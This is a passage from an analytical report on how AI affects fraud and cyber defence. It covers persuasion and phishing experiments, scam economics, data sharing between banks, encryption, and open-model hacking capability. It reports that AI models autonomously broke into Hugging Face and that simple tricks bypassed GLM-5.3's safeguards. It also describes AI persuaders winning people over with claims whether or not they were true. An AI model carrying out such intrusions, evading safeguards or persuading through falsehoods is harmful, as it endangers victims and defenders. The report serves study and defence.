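With about 25 people in each group, the difference between 54% and 56% is less than one person, while the difference between 12% and 54% is about ten people, which is too large to be luck. The AI did no better than the experts, but an expert has to spend time on each target, while a program can write to thousands of people. Tailored phishing therefore no longer has to be limited to valuable targets.

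The result covers only one step of an attack, since clicking a link does not hand over money or a password. Real messages also have to get past a mail filter, and the volunteers had agreed to take part in a study. The models date from 2024, so a repeat with current ones might well favour the AI.

### Conversations with an AI persuader

Scams that grow out of long conversations are closer to the types that are rising in Britain. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 text conversations. Volunteers rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a person without being told which, and then rated it again. The table shows how far each group of persuaders moved opinion compared with an unrelated chat, and how much further the AI moved it.

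| Human persuaders | Effect of the humans | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers chosen at random | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, averaged eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Before the coached round, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and looked at what it would have said in their place. No individual human persuader had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

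In another experiment, volunteers could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a company that had raised funds for the charity for years. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21p and the canvassers raised it by 7p.

Most of the AI's lead seems to have come from speed. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI replied almost at once with 294. When the AI had to write as slowly and as briefly as a debater, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Conversations with more factual claims persuaded people more, whether or not the claims were true, and participants were poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with participants' feeling that their partner had lied.

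That last result is probably the most worrying one for fraud, since scammers can lie. But nobody in the experiments tried to steal anything, the sums were tiny, and the participants had signed up to chat with strangers. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on a new donation was no longer detectable. This fading matters little when a victim pays the same day, but investment and romance scams need trust that lasts, and the experiments did not test whether repeated conversations would maintain it.

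### The scammer's false alarms

Scammers also have a detection problem, which Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, described in *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?* (2012). Sending email costs almost nothing, but each reply starts a conversation that takes a person's time. Most people who reply will never pay, and if there are too many of these false alarms, the scam loses money.

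This explains why many scam emails are so obviously scams. A ridiculous story about a prince puts off nearly everyone who would become suspicious later, and the few who reply are unusually likely to pay. The bad email saves the scammer from having to work out who is gullible. Ignoring the cost of talking to the real victims,

profit = victims who reply × gain per victim − other replies × cost per conversation

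Suppose that a million people receive an email and 100 of them could be talked into paying $2,000. An obvious scam draws replies from 50 of those 100 and from 500 other people. A convincing scam draws replies from 90 of the 100 and from 20,000 other people. A human scammer earning $10 an hour spends two hours on each reply from someone who won't pay, while an AI handles each one for ten cents.

| | Obvious scam | Convincing scam |
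|---|---|---|
| Money from victims | $100,000 | $180,000 |
| Cost of other replies, human | $10,000 | $400,000 |
| Profit, human | $90,000 | −$220,000 |
| Cost of other replies, AI | $50 | $2,000 |
| Profit, AI | $99,950 | $178,000 |

With human labour, only the obvious scam is profitable. With AI, the convincing scam pays almost twice as much as the obvious one and takes money from 90 people instead of 50. It becomes the more profitable of the two once a conversation costs less than about $4.10.

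The numbers of replies are invented, but ten cents per conversation is realistic. In the persuasion experiments, the AI typically wrote about six messages of 300 words each, or roughly 2,400 tokens in total. At $25 per million tokens, writing them costs six cents, and reading the other side's messages adds a little. A scam conversation ten times as long would cost about $1. A criminal running an open-weight model might pay less.

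Cheaper conversation also makes smaller thefts profitable. If each victim in the example had only $100 to lose, the obvious scam would lose $5,000 with human labour, and the convincing one would earn $7,000 with AI. Volunteers who waste scammers' time by pretending to be victims would also do less damage. *Artificial Influence* (2023) noted that AI systems do not tire and often cost less than people to keep talking.

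Herley's limit remains, because a scam has other costs. Scammers need accounts to receive the stolen money, and 90 victims may require more mule accounts than 50. UK Finance says that 12,438 money mules were disrupted in 2025. If conversation becomes nearly free, these accounts are likely to become the scarcest thing a scammer needs. The British rule that charges receiving banks for half of each refund targets them.

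### Forecasts and official counts

In 2024 the consulting firm Deloitte predicted that generative AI could push American fraud losses to $40 billion by 2027, from $12.3 billion in 2023. At a steady growth rate, about 34% a year, losses would have been $16.5 billion in 2024 and $22 billion in 2025. The FBI's totals for those years were about $16.6 billion and $20.9 billion. Losses have followed the forecast fairly closely, though they would have to grow by 38% a year in 2026 and 2027 to reach $40 billion.

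The FBI's 2025 figures are the first to include a count of complaints that mention AI. PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025* reports 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million, or 2% of complaints and 4% of losses. Total losses grew by about $4.3 billion in 2025, so the recorded AI cases could explain at most about a fifth of the growth, even if none of them would have happened without AI.

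The average loss in an AI complaint was about $40,000, close to the average of about $39,000 for online fraud as a whole. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that $632 million of the $8.6 billion lost to investment scams, the largest category, had a confirmed link to AI, and that the FBI thinks its AI figures may be too low.

Victims' reports of AI use probably undercount it. Victims can report only what they notice, and few could tell whether a model wrote the messages. In the persuasion study, people who talked to the slowed-down AI found it more human than the fast one, and a scammer can slow a model down in the same way. The count could also be too high if some victims mentioned AI only because the fake investment was an "AI trading" product.

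### How much of the rise is due to AI

Sceptics can point out that most recorded losses have no known link to AI, but this is weak evidence because the complaint forms would miss most uses of AI. Their better argument is that the pattern of losses also fits other explanations.

Some fraud trends began before the current AI tools were available. British romance scams rose from 2,325 cases in 2020 to 3,649 in 2022, and ChatGPT was only released at the end of that year. Growth then sped up, from 14% in 2023 to 25% in 2024 and 22% in 2025. AI could have caused the acceleration, but many of those scams began well before the banks recorded them.

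Losses from chief-executive and bank impersonation, the frauds that people most often associate with AI, fell in Britain in 2025, even though cloned voices and fake videos should make both easier. There were only 197 cases of chief-executive fraud. Name checks and warnings may have outweighed any help from AI, which would suggest that such controls can work even against better imitation.

By Herley's argument, if scammers could talk to victims with less effort, poorer or less promising victims would also become worth pursuing, and the average loss should fall. In Britain, it instead rose in 2025 in all four of the growing types, from about £13,400 to £14,900 for investment scams and from about £590 to £670 for purchases. More persuasive scammers could have caused this by getting more out of each victim, but so could a good year for real investments, which makes fake ones easier to believe.

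The number of attempts fits the AI explanation better. BioCatch, a company that sells fraud detection, says in UK Finance's 2026 report that scam attempts at nine British institutions rose by 62% in 2025. Losses rose by 19%, so if the two figures are comparable, the loss per attempt fell by about a quarter. This pattern would be expected if attacks became cheaper while defences improved. However, this is a vendor's count, and better detection also finds more attempts. The banks that Open Banking consulted said that manipulating customers was still the main cause of fraud, and that fraud was becoming more sophisticated but not fundamentally different.

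AI has therefore probably added to scam losses, but nobody can yet say by how much. For AI to account for all of the growth in American losses in 2025, the true losses involving AI would have to be about five times the FBI's count. Nothing in the public record rules that out. The best evidence would be the scammers' conversations with their victims, but most of those are on messaging services and social networks that neither the banks nor the FBI can search freely.

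## Who holds the data and what happens without it

Evidence of a single fraud is usually spread across several companies and people. Suppose a caller posing as a bank persuades a customer to read out a one-time code, then uses it with stolen card details to buy a laptop from an online shop.

| Who | What they can observe | What they are missing |
|---|---|---|
| Card network | This payment, the card's history, and other banks' cards at the same shop | The call, and usually the contents of the basket |
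| Large bank | The customer's account, the request for a code, and other customers' reports of similar calls | The call, and victims at other banks |
| Small bank | The same kinds of records, but perhaps for this victim alone | The call, and nearly all the other victims |
| Shop | The basket, the buyer's device and the delivery address | The cardholder's usual spending |
| Phone company | The caller's number and how many strangers it rang that day | The conversation and the payment |
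| Customer | The whole conversation | Whether anyone else had the same call |

A large bank can tell a pattern of fraud from an isolated case much more easily than a small bank can. If a gang defrauds 1,000 of 100 million cardholders at random, a bank that issued a fifth of the cards has about 200 victims. A bank that issued one card in a thousand can expect one victim, with only a 26% chance of two or more. However good the small bank's model is, it has almost no examples of the gang's method to learn from.

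Fraud also differs between banks because their customers differ. *Scalable and Verifiable Federated Learning for Cross-Institution Financial Fraud Detection* (Panth and Nigam, 2026) describes two hypothetical banks. One serves ordinary shoppers, and its fraud consists of many small purchases at petrol stations. The other serves the wealthy, and its fraud consists of single large purchases of luxury goods. A model trained only on one bank's records would miss the other's fraud.

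If these gaps hold defenders back, detection should improve when they pool their data and get worse when they lose access to it.

### Pooling attack logs

The most detailed measurements of pooling come from computer security, and they are old. Freudiger, De Cristofaro and Brito (2015), in *Controlled Data Sharing for Collaborative Predictive Blacklisting*, used two months of logs from DShield, a project to which organisations volunteer records of suspicious traffic. Each entry gives the attacker's internet address, the port it tried to reach, the time and a code for the organisation it attacked. The researchers tried to predict which addresses would attack an organisation the next day, using a simple forecast:

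forecast for tomorrow = 0.9 × today + 0.09 × yesterday + 0.009 × the day before, and so on

In practice this predicts that today's attackers will come back, so an organisation that knows about more attacks can predict more of them.

The researchers repeatedly picked 100 organisations at random and let the 50 most promising pairs share data. The best way to choose pairs was to count the attackers that two organisations had in common, which favoured partners with large logs. Organisations that shared only their records of these common attackers made 105% more correct predictions on average than they had alone, with 4% more false alarms. Sharing entire logs added little to the correct predictions but raised false alarms by 55%.

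In *On Collaborative Predictive Blacklisting*, Melis, Pyrgelis and De Cristofaro (2018) tested the idea again on 70 organisations that regularly reported to DShield. They also rebuilt an earlier system in which a central body collects everyone's logs and sends each organisation a tailored list of likely attackers.

| Data behind the forecast | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The organisation's own logs | 59% | 18% | 0.26 to 0.28 |
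| Everyone's logs, pooled centrally | 66% | 8% | 0.14 |
| Own logs and common attackers, shared among similar organisations | 74% | 19% | 0.30 |

Pooling data centrally nearly doubled the average organisation's correct predictions, but it multiplied false alarms by 5 to 50. The central system also used a different forecasting method, which could explain part of the difference in results. However, when the researchers kept the method fixed and changed only what similar organisations shared, sharing everything still gave a precision of about 10%.

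Selective sharing was more precise because an attacker's past targets help predict its next one. An address that has attacked both a hospital and a university is probably working through a set of targets that includes both, so the hospital's records help predict its next attack on the university. An address that has attacked only the hospital may never try the university, so adding it to the university's list usually produces a false alarm. The drawback is that selective sharing cannot warn an organisation about an attacker that has never targeted it.

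The gain in the last row of the table is modest and covers only the third or so of cases in which an organisation closely resembled others. When every organisation took part, F1 was 0.27, about the same as with an organisation's own logs. The 2015 method also did much worse in the new test, with 13% more correct predictions instead of 105%. One likely reason is that the 2018 study used regular contributors with large logs, who had less to learn from others than organisations picked at random.

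The scoring penalized pooling because it counted a flagged address as a false alarm if it did not appear the next day, even if it was malicious. But a defender who can act on only a fixed number of addresses would have the same problem, since each address that never appears takes the place of one that might.

### Joint fraud models

Banks are testing the same idea on payment data, most of it artificial. Swift (2025), which runs the messaging network that banks use for international transfers, reported on experiments with 13 financial institutions. In one of them, the institutions trained a joint model by federated learning. A coordinator sends the same model to every bank, and each bank trains it on its own customers' records, which never leave the bank, and returns only the changes to the model's parameters. The coordinator then combines the changes and sends out the improved model.

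In Swift's test, the joint model was twice as effective at finding known frauds as a model trained on one institution's data. Swift used ten million artificial transactions and did not publish the starting detection rate or the number of false alarms. In a simulation, the designers decide how often a fraud crosses from one bank to another, which largely determines how much the banks gain from cooperating. Project Hertha, which also used synthetic data, found an overall gain of 12% or less from network data.

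Swift planned a second phase with real transactions. It had earlier announced a separate test of an improved fraud-control tool on customers' live traffic. Neither announcement includes results from real payments.

Panth and Nigam divided a public set of 284,807 real card payments among ten simulated banks. A model trained jointly across the banks caught 91.2% of the fraud, while models that each bank trained alone caught 68% on average. Much of that gain is to be expected from training on about ten times as much data. All the payments also came from one source, so every field and label meant the same thing at each simulated bank. The headline figures do not include false alarms.

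Their main contribution concerns privacy. An attacker can sometimes reconstruct a bank's transactions from the parameter changes it sends. To prevent this, banks add random numbers that cancel out in the total. Suppose bank A's change is 3 and bank B's is 5, and they secretly agree on the number 100. A adds it and sends 103, B subtracts it and sends −95, and the coordinator gets the correct total of 8 without learning either bank's change. If B's connection fails before it sends anything, the 100 doesn't cancel, so A helps the coordinator remove it.

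The method also checks that each bank's submission is consistent, but Panth and Nigam acknowledge that it cannot detect a well-formed update that a dishonest bank designed to do harm. The secrecy that protects customers also hides the evidence of sabotage.

Computing and network demands are probably not the main obstacle. Melis and colleagues found that a related scheme for comparing attack logs would need about 58 milliseconds of computing and 120 kilobytes of traffic for each of 1,000 organisations. These methods let organisations combine what they know without handing over raw records, but none of these tests measured whether this reduces fraud losses.

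Five banks in Singapore have gone further and begun to pool real transaction data to identify scams, according to PYMNTS's *Singapore Steps Up Use of AI to Combat Fraud* (2026), though it is too early for results. PYMNTS's *New Forum Wants Banks Speaking the Same Fraud Language* (2026) reports that American payment companies have plenty of fraud data but have yet to agree on what it means, and that the standards committee X9 has set up a forum to settle this. If one bank records a tricked customer's payment as fraud and another records it as a dispute, a model trained on both banks' data gets contradictory labels for identical cases.

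### Errors that spread through a pool

Husnain Bajwa, an executive at the fraud-prevention company SEON, rejects FICO's claim that pooled data makes better fraud models. Bajwa (2025) says in *The consortium conundrum* that protecting privacy in pooled data means removing exact identifiers, blurring the order of events and cutting the links between people and companies, the details that reveal fraud. He also says that pooled data is often out of date and that members of a pool cannot tell where an entry came from.

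Bajwa gives no measurements, and SEON has as much commercial interest in its view as FICO has in the opposite one. Project Hertha is evidence against the strong form of the claim, because its coded identifiers still helped banks find criminal accounts. The point about stale data is more convincing, because the SNARE spam detector quickly lost accuracy without retraining.

Sharing fraud lists also spreads wrong entries. Suppose a customer has accounts at three banks, and one bank wrongly lists them as a fraudster. If the banks don't share their lists, the customer loses one account and keeps the other two. If the banks share their lists and act on them, the customer loses all three. The damage triples even though the banks make no more mistakes than before.

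Members of a pool may also make mistakes at the same time. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, adapt a simple model of crowded trading, in which many funds follow the same signal, to fraud detection:

bank's error = average + β × shared signal + √(1 − β²) × bank's own signal

Each bank uses two signals that vary randomly: one shared with other banks, such as a pooled blacklist or a vendor's score, and one of its own. The parameter β, between 0 and 1, measures how heavily the bank relies on the shared signal. The correlation between two banks' errors is β².

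Suppose each of two banks has a bad week, wrongly refusing an unusual number of customers, 5% of the time. If they share nothing, their bad weeks coincide in 0.25% of weeks, or about once in eight years. If β is 0.9, the correlation is 0.81, and their bad weeks coincide in about 2.5% of weeks, more than once a year. Neither bank has more bad weeks than before, so neither would notice the change in its own records. But if a customer has a card from each bank and one is refused, the other is now much more likely to be refused too.

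Aldridge and Krawciw argue that β is probably higher in fraud detection than in trading, because banks join a pool to rely on it, a few vendors supply much of the industry, and a large data breach affects every member at once. They have no fraud data to test this. Their figures, a rise in the chance of a joint loss from 39.2% to 79.3% under stress, come from a trading simulation that they tuned to produce those numbers. Most of that rise comes from their assumption that each trader's own chance of a loss rises from 60% to 85%, not from crowding. With that assumption, even two unrelated traders would go from a 36% chance of losing together to 72%.

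The model is still useful because it suggests that a bank could measure how much its decision depends on shared data. The paper proposes that regulators require banks to disclose this. The same reasoning applies to missed fraud, since a criminal who finds a payment that the shared score lets through can probably repeat it at every member bank.

### What the law allows

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, can allow institutions to share personal data without consent to prevent fraud. Consent is one of its six possible grounds for using personal data, and its Recital 47 recognises processing that is "strictly necessary for the purposes of preventing fraud" as a legitimate interest. Panth and Nigam's claim that European and Californian privacy laws forbid institutions to transfer personal data to one another without explicit consent is therefore too strong,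 at least for Europe. A bank that relies on legitimate interest must still weigh it against the customer's rights and share no more than it needs, so the law favours selective sharing, which also worked better in the DShield experiments.

In the United States, section 314(b) of the Patriot Act protects financial institutions from liability when they share information with each other about suspected money laundering or terrorist financing. Taking part is voluntary, and an institution must first notify FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime bureau. Banks had been unsure how far this protection covered scams. In June 2026 FinCEN clarified what banks may share to stop scams and said they may share it in real time (Pape, 2026, *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says*). The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, welcomed the clarification but wants Congress to write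 it into law.

The European Commission's 2023 proposal for a payment services regulation would let payment companies exchange the account numbers of suspected fraudsters. It presumes that a company has enough evidence to share an account number once at least two of its customers have reported it. This threshold suits large banks better. The small bank in the earlier example would have two victims only about a quarter of the time, even if the gang used a single account.

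These openings mainly help banks share data with each other. The American rule covers only financial institutions, so it leaves out the phone and messaging companies that hold much of the evidence about scams.

### Losing the contents of messages

Messaging companies that use end-to-end encryption have given up data they used to have or could have had. Only the sender and the recipient can read a message, so the provider cannot scan it.

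In 2014 Hearn predicted that encrypting email so that providers could not read it would cripple spam filtering. Providers would have to trust each user's own software to report which links and other fields a message contained. Spammers could then invent reports of good mail without the expense of sending themselves real messages, as they must with ordinary email. Software on users' devices would also reveal which fields the filter checks.

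In *Content-Oblivious Trust and Safety Techniques*, Pfefferkorn (2022) surveyed online services about how they detect abuse and which method was most useful against each kind. She received 13 usable responses from 11 organisations, including WhatsApp, Facebook Messenger and a provider of encrypted messaging. All 13 relied on reports from users or outsiders. Nine scanned content automatically, and nine used metadata, meaning information about an account or message other than its contents, such as the internet address or the number of messages sent per minute.

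| Type of abuse | Content scanning | Metadata | User reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Fake accounts and bots | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Phishing or malware | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Child sexual abuse imagery | 7 | 0 | 2 |

Scanning was far ahead only for child abuse imagery, where software can compare files with a database of known images. Among the nine services that used scanning, it came first for phishing, with four votes to two for user reports. This makes sense because a phishing message usually contains a link that a filter can check.

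These are the opinions of a few managers, mostly at large American companies, and Pfefferkorn did not define "most useful" or measure detection rates. She also counts user reports as a method that needs no access to content, but a person who reports a message normally hands it to the provider. Under encryption, the provider therefore still gets samples of abusive messages, chosen and labelled by their recipients. It loses the contents of legitimate messages, which Hearn thought were just as important.

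WhatsApp is the largest test of his prediction. It banned about 2 million accounts a month in 2019, according to *WhatsApp Bans 2 Million Fake or Abusive Accounts Each Month* (Reisinger, 2019). It now bans tens of millions a month, often without a recent user report, according to Meta's *Our Policies Against Scams and Fraud*. The increase could reflect better detection, more abuse or both.

*WhatsApp's Big Crackdown! Over 44 Lakh Indian Accounts Banned* (Sakshi Post, 2026) reports that WhatsApp banned 4,429,500 accounts in India in October 2026, including 1,052,700 (24%) that no user had reported before the ban. Users had presumably reported the rest. On Facebook, where Meta can read posts, Meta says it found 99.5% of the spam it removed in late 2025 before anyone reported it. The two figures are not directly comparable because one counts accounts and the other counts posts, but the gap is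 so wide that WhatsApp probably relies more on user reports than Facebook does.

Reports can also lead a provider to accounts that nobody has reported. In a case before an Indian court, initial reports identified about 3,800 scam accounts, and WhatsApp's systems then uncovered a larger network and banned more than 9,400 accounts, according to The Bridge Chronicle's *Over 9,400 WhatsApp Accounts Banned in India in 2026*. WhatsApp did not disclose how it found the network, but a provider can find such accounts without reading messages if they share devices, phone numbers or patterns of activity.

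In the first half of 2025, WhatsApp took down 6.8 million accounts linked to criminal scam centres, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *WhatsApp takes down 6.8 million accounts linked to criminal scam centers* (2025). Clair Deevy, a WhatsApp director quoted by Dawn (2025), said the company disabled the accounts before the criminals could use them. It therefore must have relied on information about how people created the accounts or what devices they used, rather than on message contents.

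WhatsApp does not say how many honest users it bans by mistake. On 3 August 2026 it locked a number of accounts for a review that would typically take 24 hours, telling users it was checking their "account activity and device info". The Pioneer's *Several WhatsApp users say their accounts 'put under review'* (2026) quotes one user who depended on the app for work and had received no warning. Hindustan Times' *WhatsApp reacts as multiple accounts, including in India, put under review* (2026) reports that WhatsApp acknowledged mistakes can occur but did not explain what had triggered the reviews. A filter that judges accounts by their behaviour has to act on the whole account, so its mistakes harm users more than putting a message in the wrong folder does.

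WhatsApp's experience shows that, for bulk abuse, a company with central control of its service can make up for much of the lost message content with sign-up records, account behaviour and user reports. Spam leaves traces in all three because spammers have to contact many people. This does not refute Hearn, who was writing mainly about email and thought that WhatsApp's central control put it in "the easiest position".

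Romance and investment scams are harder to detect this way. A scammer who talks to ten people for two months may look much like any other user, and the best evidence is in the conversation. Pfefferkorn's survey had no category for scams, and WhatsApp's ban counts leave out the scammers it missed. With encryption, often only the victim has that evidence, and the victim has been persuaded to trust the scammer.

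## What this implies for forecasts as open models spread

Open-weight models give a scammer and a bank the same software, but they don't give the scammer the bank's payment histories or its power to refuse a payment. A forecast therefore has to treat access to models separately from access to payment data and control over payments.

### How far open models trail

The best open models trail the best closed ones by several months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of estimates from a research institute that tracks AI progress, put the average lag in general capability at about three months in October 2025. Epoch AI estimated four months for early 2026. The lag is longer for hacking. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimated in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was as good at hacking as the best closed models had been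 six or seven months earlier.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, got similar results in July 2026. According to its report *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the older GLM-5.2 trailed the frontier by four months on 70 short hacking tasks and by almost seven on a simulated attack on a company network. Open models from the first nine months of 2025 had trailed by six to ten months. Epoch AI and AISI used different tests, so it is unclear whether the gap has stopped narrowing.

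A single test can make the gap between open and closed models seem to disappear. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known software flaws. That beat two closed models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 on hacking tasks, which may have helped it more on this test than on hacking in general.

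*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why the gap persists while capabilities spread. Training a model to a given level of performance gets cheaper every year. The cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. Cheaper training lets more people reach a given level, which Pilz, Heim and Brown call the access effect. It also lets the biggest spenders get a better model for the same money, the performance effect, so the leaders stay ahead. When a developer publishes a model's parameters, everyone else can skip the cost of training.

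The leaders' advantage shrinks on tasks where extra skill stops helping. Writing a convincing phishing email may already be such a task, since AI matched human experts in the 2024 experiment on volunteers. A scammer who only needs emails gains little from a better model, so a four-month lag does little to protect the scammer's targets. Finding software flaws shows no sign of such a limit, so the lag can give defenders more time there.

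Anthropic tried to use that time by giving selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build complete attacks by itself. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. GLM-5.3, which has strong abilities of the same kind, arrived about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has an interest in that comparison. The head start also helps defenders less than the 10,000 figure suggests, because a flaw stays dangerous until its owner fixes it and users install the fix.

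Access to computing power also remains unequal, but this matters less as prices fall. AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated break-in cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model. Many criminals can afford these prices, though a large company can run many more copies of a model.

### The offence–defence balance

Forecasters often describe the contest as an offence–defence balance. The idea comes from the study of war, where scholars argued that states have more reason to strike when attacking is easier than defending. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, notes an old rule of thumb that an invading army must be three times the size of the defending one. Many people think attackers have the advantage in hacking, but there is no consensus, so Lohn asks which way AI will move the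 balance instead of who is ahead now.

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe asked how the balance between attack and defence changes when both sides invest more. According to Pilz and colleagues, Garfinkel and Dafoe reviewed a range of military cases and found that the answer varied widely, with some technologies, such as missiles, probably favouring the attacker. Equal gains for both sides therefore don't necessarily cancel out.

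Software flaws show how the balance can change direction. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders search independently, each with the same chance p of finding any given flaw. Attackers can use the flaws they find and defenders miss, which number 100 × p × (1 − p) on average. The last column of the table assumes a fifth of users never install fixes.

| Chance that each side finds a flaw | Flaws that only attackers find | Average number of flaws attackers can use against a user, with a fifth unpatched |
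|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9 |
| 50% | 25 | 30 |
| 90% | 9 | 25 |
| 99% | 1 | 21 |

Better tools help attackers at first, because defenders still miss many of the flaws attackers find. Later they help defenders, who by then find nearly all the flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software attacks predicts the same pattern. But if a fifth of users never install fixes, most of the later improvement disappears.

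The example probably overstates the danger in one respect. Attackers and defenders who run the same open model will tend to find the same flaws, so fewer will be known only to attackers. The example also leaves out the new flaws that come with new code.

Lohn collected nine arguments that defenders have the advantage in hacking and nine that attackers do. Several of the arguments for defenders resemble the explanations for success against fraud. Defenders can observe their own networks, decide how their systems work, and run large models next to their logs, while an intruder has to keep its traffic small to avoid notice. But attackers need only one success, choose when and whom to attack, and don't have to keep a service running. Lohn expects AI to strengthen some arguments on each side and concludes that no single answer covers all hacking.

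Lohn's review does not weigh the arguments against each other, so it cannot provide a probability, but it does show where private records might not give defenders an advantage. Rob Joyce, who led hacking operations at the US National Security Agency, said that his team got to know some networks better than the people who designed and protected them. Logs help only if someone reads them, so Lohn thinks AI that can check alerts around the clock would particularly help small organisations, since large ones already have staff who do this.

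### AI agents attack and defend

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, set teams of AI agents against each other in 23 matches on a hacking-practice website. The teams received identical computers with security flaws. One agent on each team had 15 minutes to break into the other team's computer while another repaired their team's. All the agents ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.

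| Outcome | Teams out of 46 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Broke into the other team's computer | 13 | 28.3% |
| Fixed a flaw and kept every service running | 11 | 23.9% |
| Fixed a flaw, kept every service running and kept the opponent out | 7 | 15.2% |

Defenders seem to do better until they also have to keep the computer working. The agents had full control of their own computers, but some used it in ways that interrupted the service, much as a bank can stop fraud by refusing legitimate payments. When the service had to stay uninterrupted, there was no statistically significant difference between attack and defence. With only 46 teams, this does not show that the two are equally easy.

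The strictest measure also counts a defending team that fixed nothing as failing, even if nobody broke in. Nobody broke into 33 of the 46 computers. The defending agents had no history of normal activity on their computers, so the matches left out one of the main advantages that banks and antivirus companies have.

*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) compares attack and defensive investigation at different budgets. It tests attack with Cybench, a set of 39 puzzles from hacking competitions in which the solver has to find a hidden code. It tests investigation with 31 questions about two attacks on an invented company, which an agent answers by searching the company's security logs. Most models ran with a limit of $2.10 per attempt, and the paper then recalculates the scores as if every attempt had stopped at $0.80.

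| Model | Attack, $0.80 | Attack, full budget | Logs, $0.80 | Logs, full budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 91.3% | 93.9% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 74.1% | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 43.9% | 43.9% | 73.8% | 77.8% |

Kassianik and colleagues conclude that extra spending helps attack more than log investigation. Results for the first two models fit this conclusion, but GPT-5.5 gained more on the logs than on attack. DeepSeek v4 Pro's results provide little evidence because its attack run was limited to only $0.75. In the best direct test, doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's budget on the logs from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%, which could be chance.

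With the same logs, scores ranged from 38.4% for GLM 4.7 Flash, a small open model, to 93.9% for Claude Opus 4.8. Using a better model therefore mattered a great deal to the defence, even though giving the same model longer attempts often did not.

The logs also mattered. Without tools, and so without the logs, Claude Fable 5's score fell from 88.4% to 19.9%, although the researchers still gave it the answers to earlier questions. GPT-5.6 Terra's score fell from 92.1% to 39.3%. Some other models' training data probably included this public material, since Claude Opus 4.8 earned half the points from the questions alone. So the scores are a poor guide to how well the models would investigate a new attack.

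Neither the attack puzzles nor AISI's simulated networks included a defender who could notice the attack and respond, and AISI's networks did not penalise a model for setting off alerts. These tests measure what an attacker can do before a defender uses telemetry and control, so a forecast that applies their success rates directly to a well-defended company will probably be too pessimistic.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

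In July 2026 an AI agent system broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attack began with a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the company's data-processing software. The agents then stole internal credentials and spread to several groups of servers over a weekend.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion through its own telemetry, which a language model was sorting for serious alerts. Investigators first tried to analyse the attack with closed models from commercial providers, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The company instead ran the open model GLM-5.2 on its own computers to examine more than 17,000 recorded events. It says this took hours, when such work usually takes days. Running the model locally also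 kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

OpenAI later said that its own models had driven the intrusion. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that they included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) rated GLM-5.2 significantly below the strongest closed American models at hacking, so the attacker probably had a stronger model than GLM-5.2, which was used to reconstruct the attack.

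The case supports the private-data view mainly for investigation. Good records let a weaker model work out what a stronger one had done, though they did not keep the intruder out. Hugging Face later changed its system so that serious alerts reach a person within minutes on any day, which suggests a faster response would have helped. The company ended the intrusion by closing the two weaknesses, rebuilding the affected machines and cancelling the credentials, all of which depended on its control of the system.

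People disagree about how far the lesson extends. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic, Papadatos, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Delangue's argument fits a mail provider or an antivirus company, which can update its defences for every customer at once. Papadatos's objection applies to organisations that have to maintain their own computers and may be slower than attackers to put an equally good model to use.

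### Code that both sides can read

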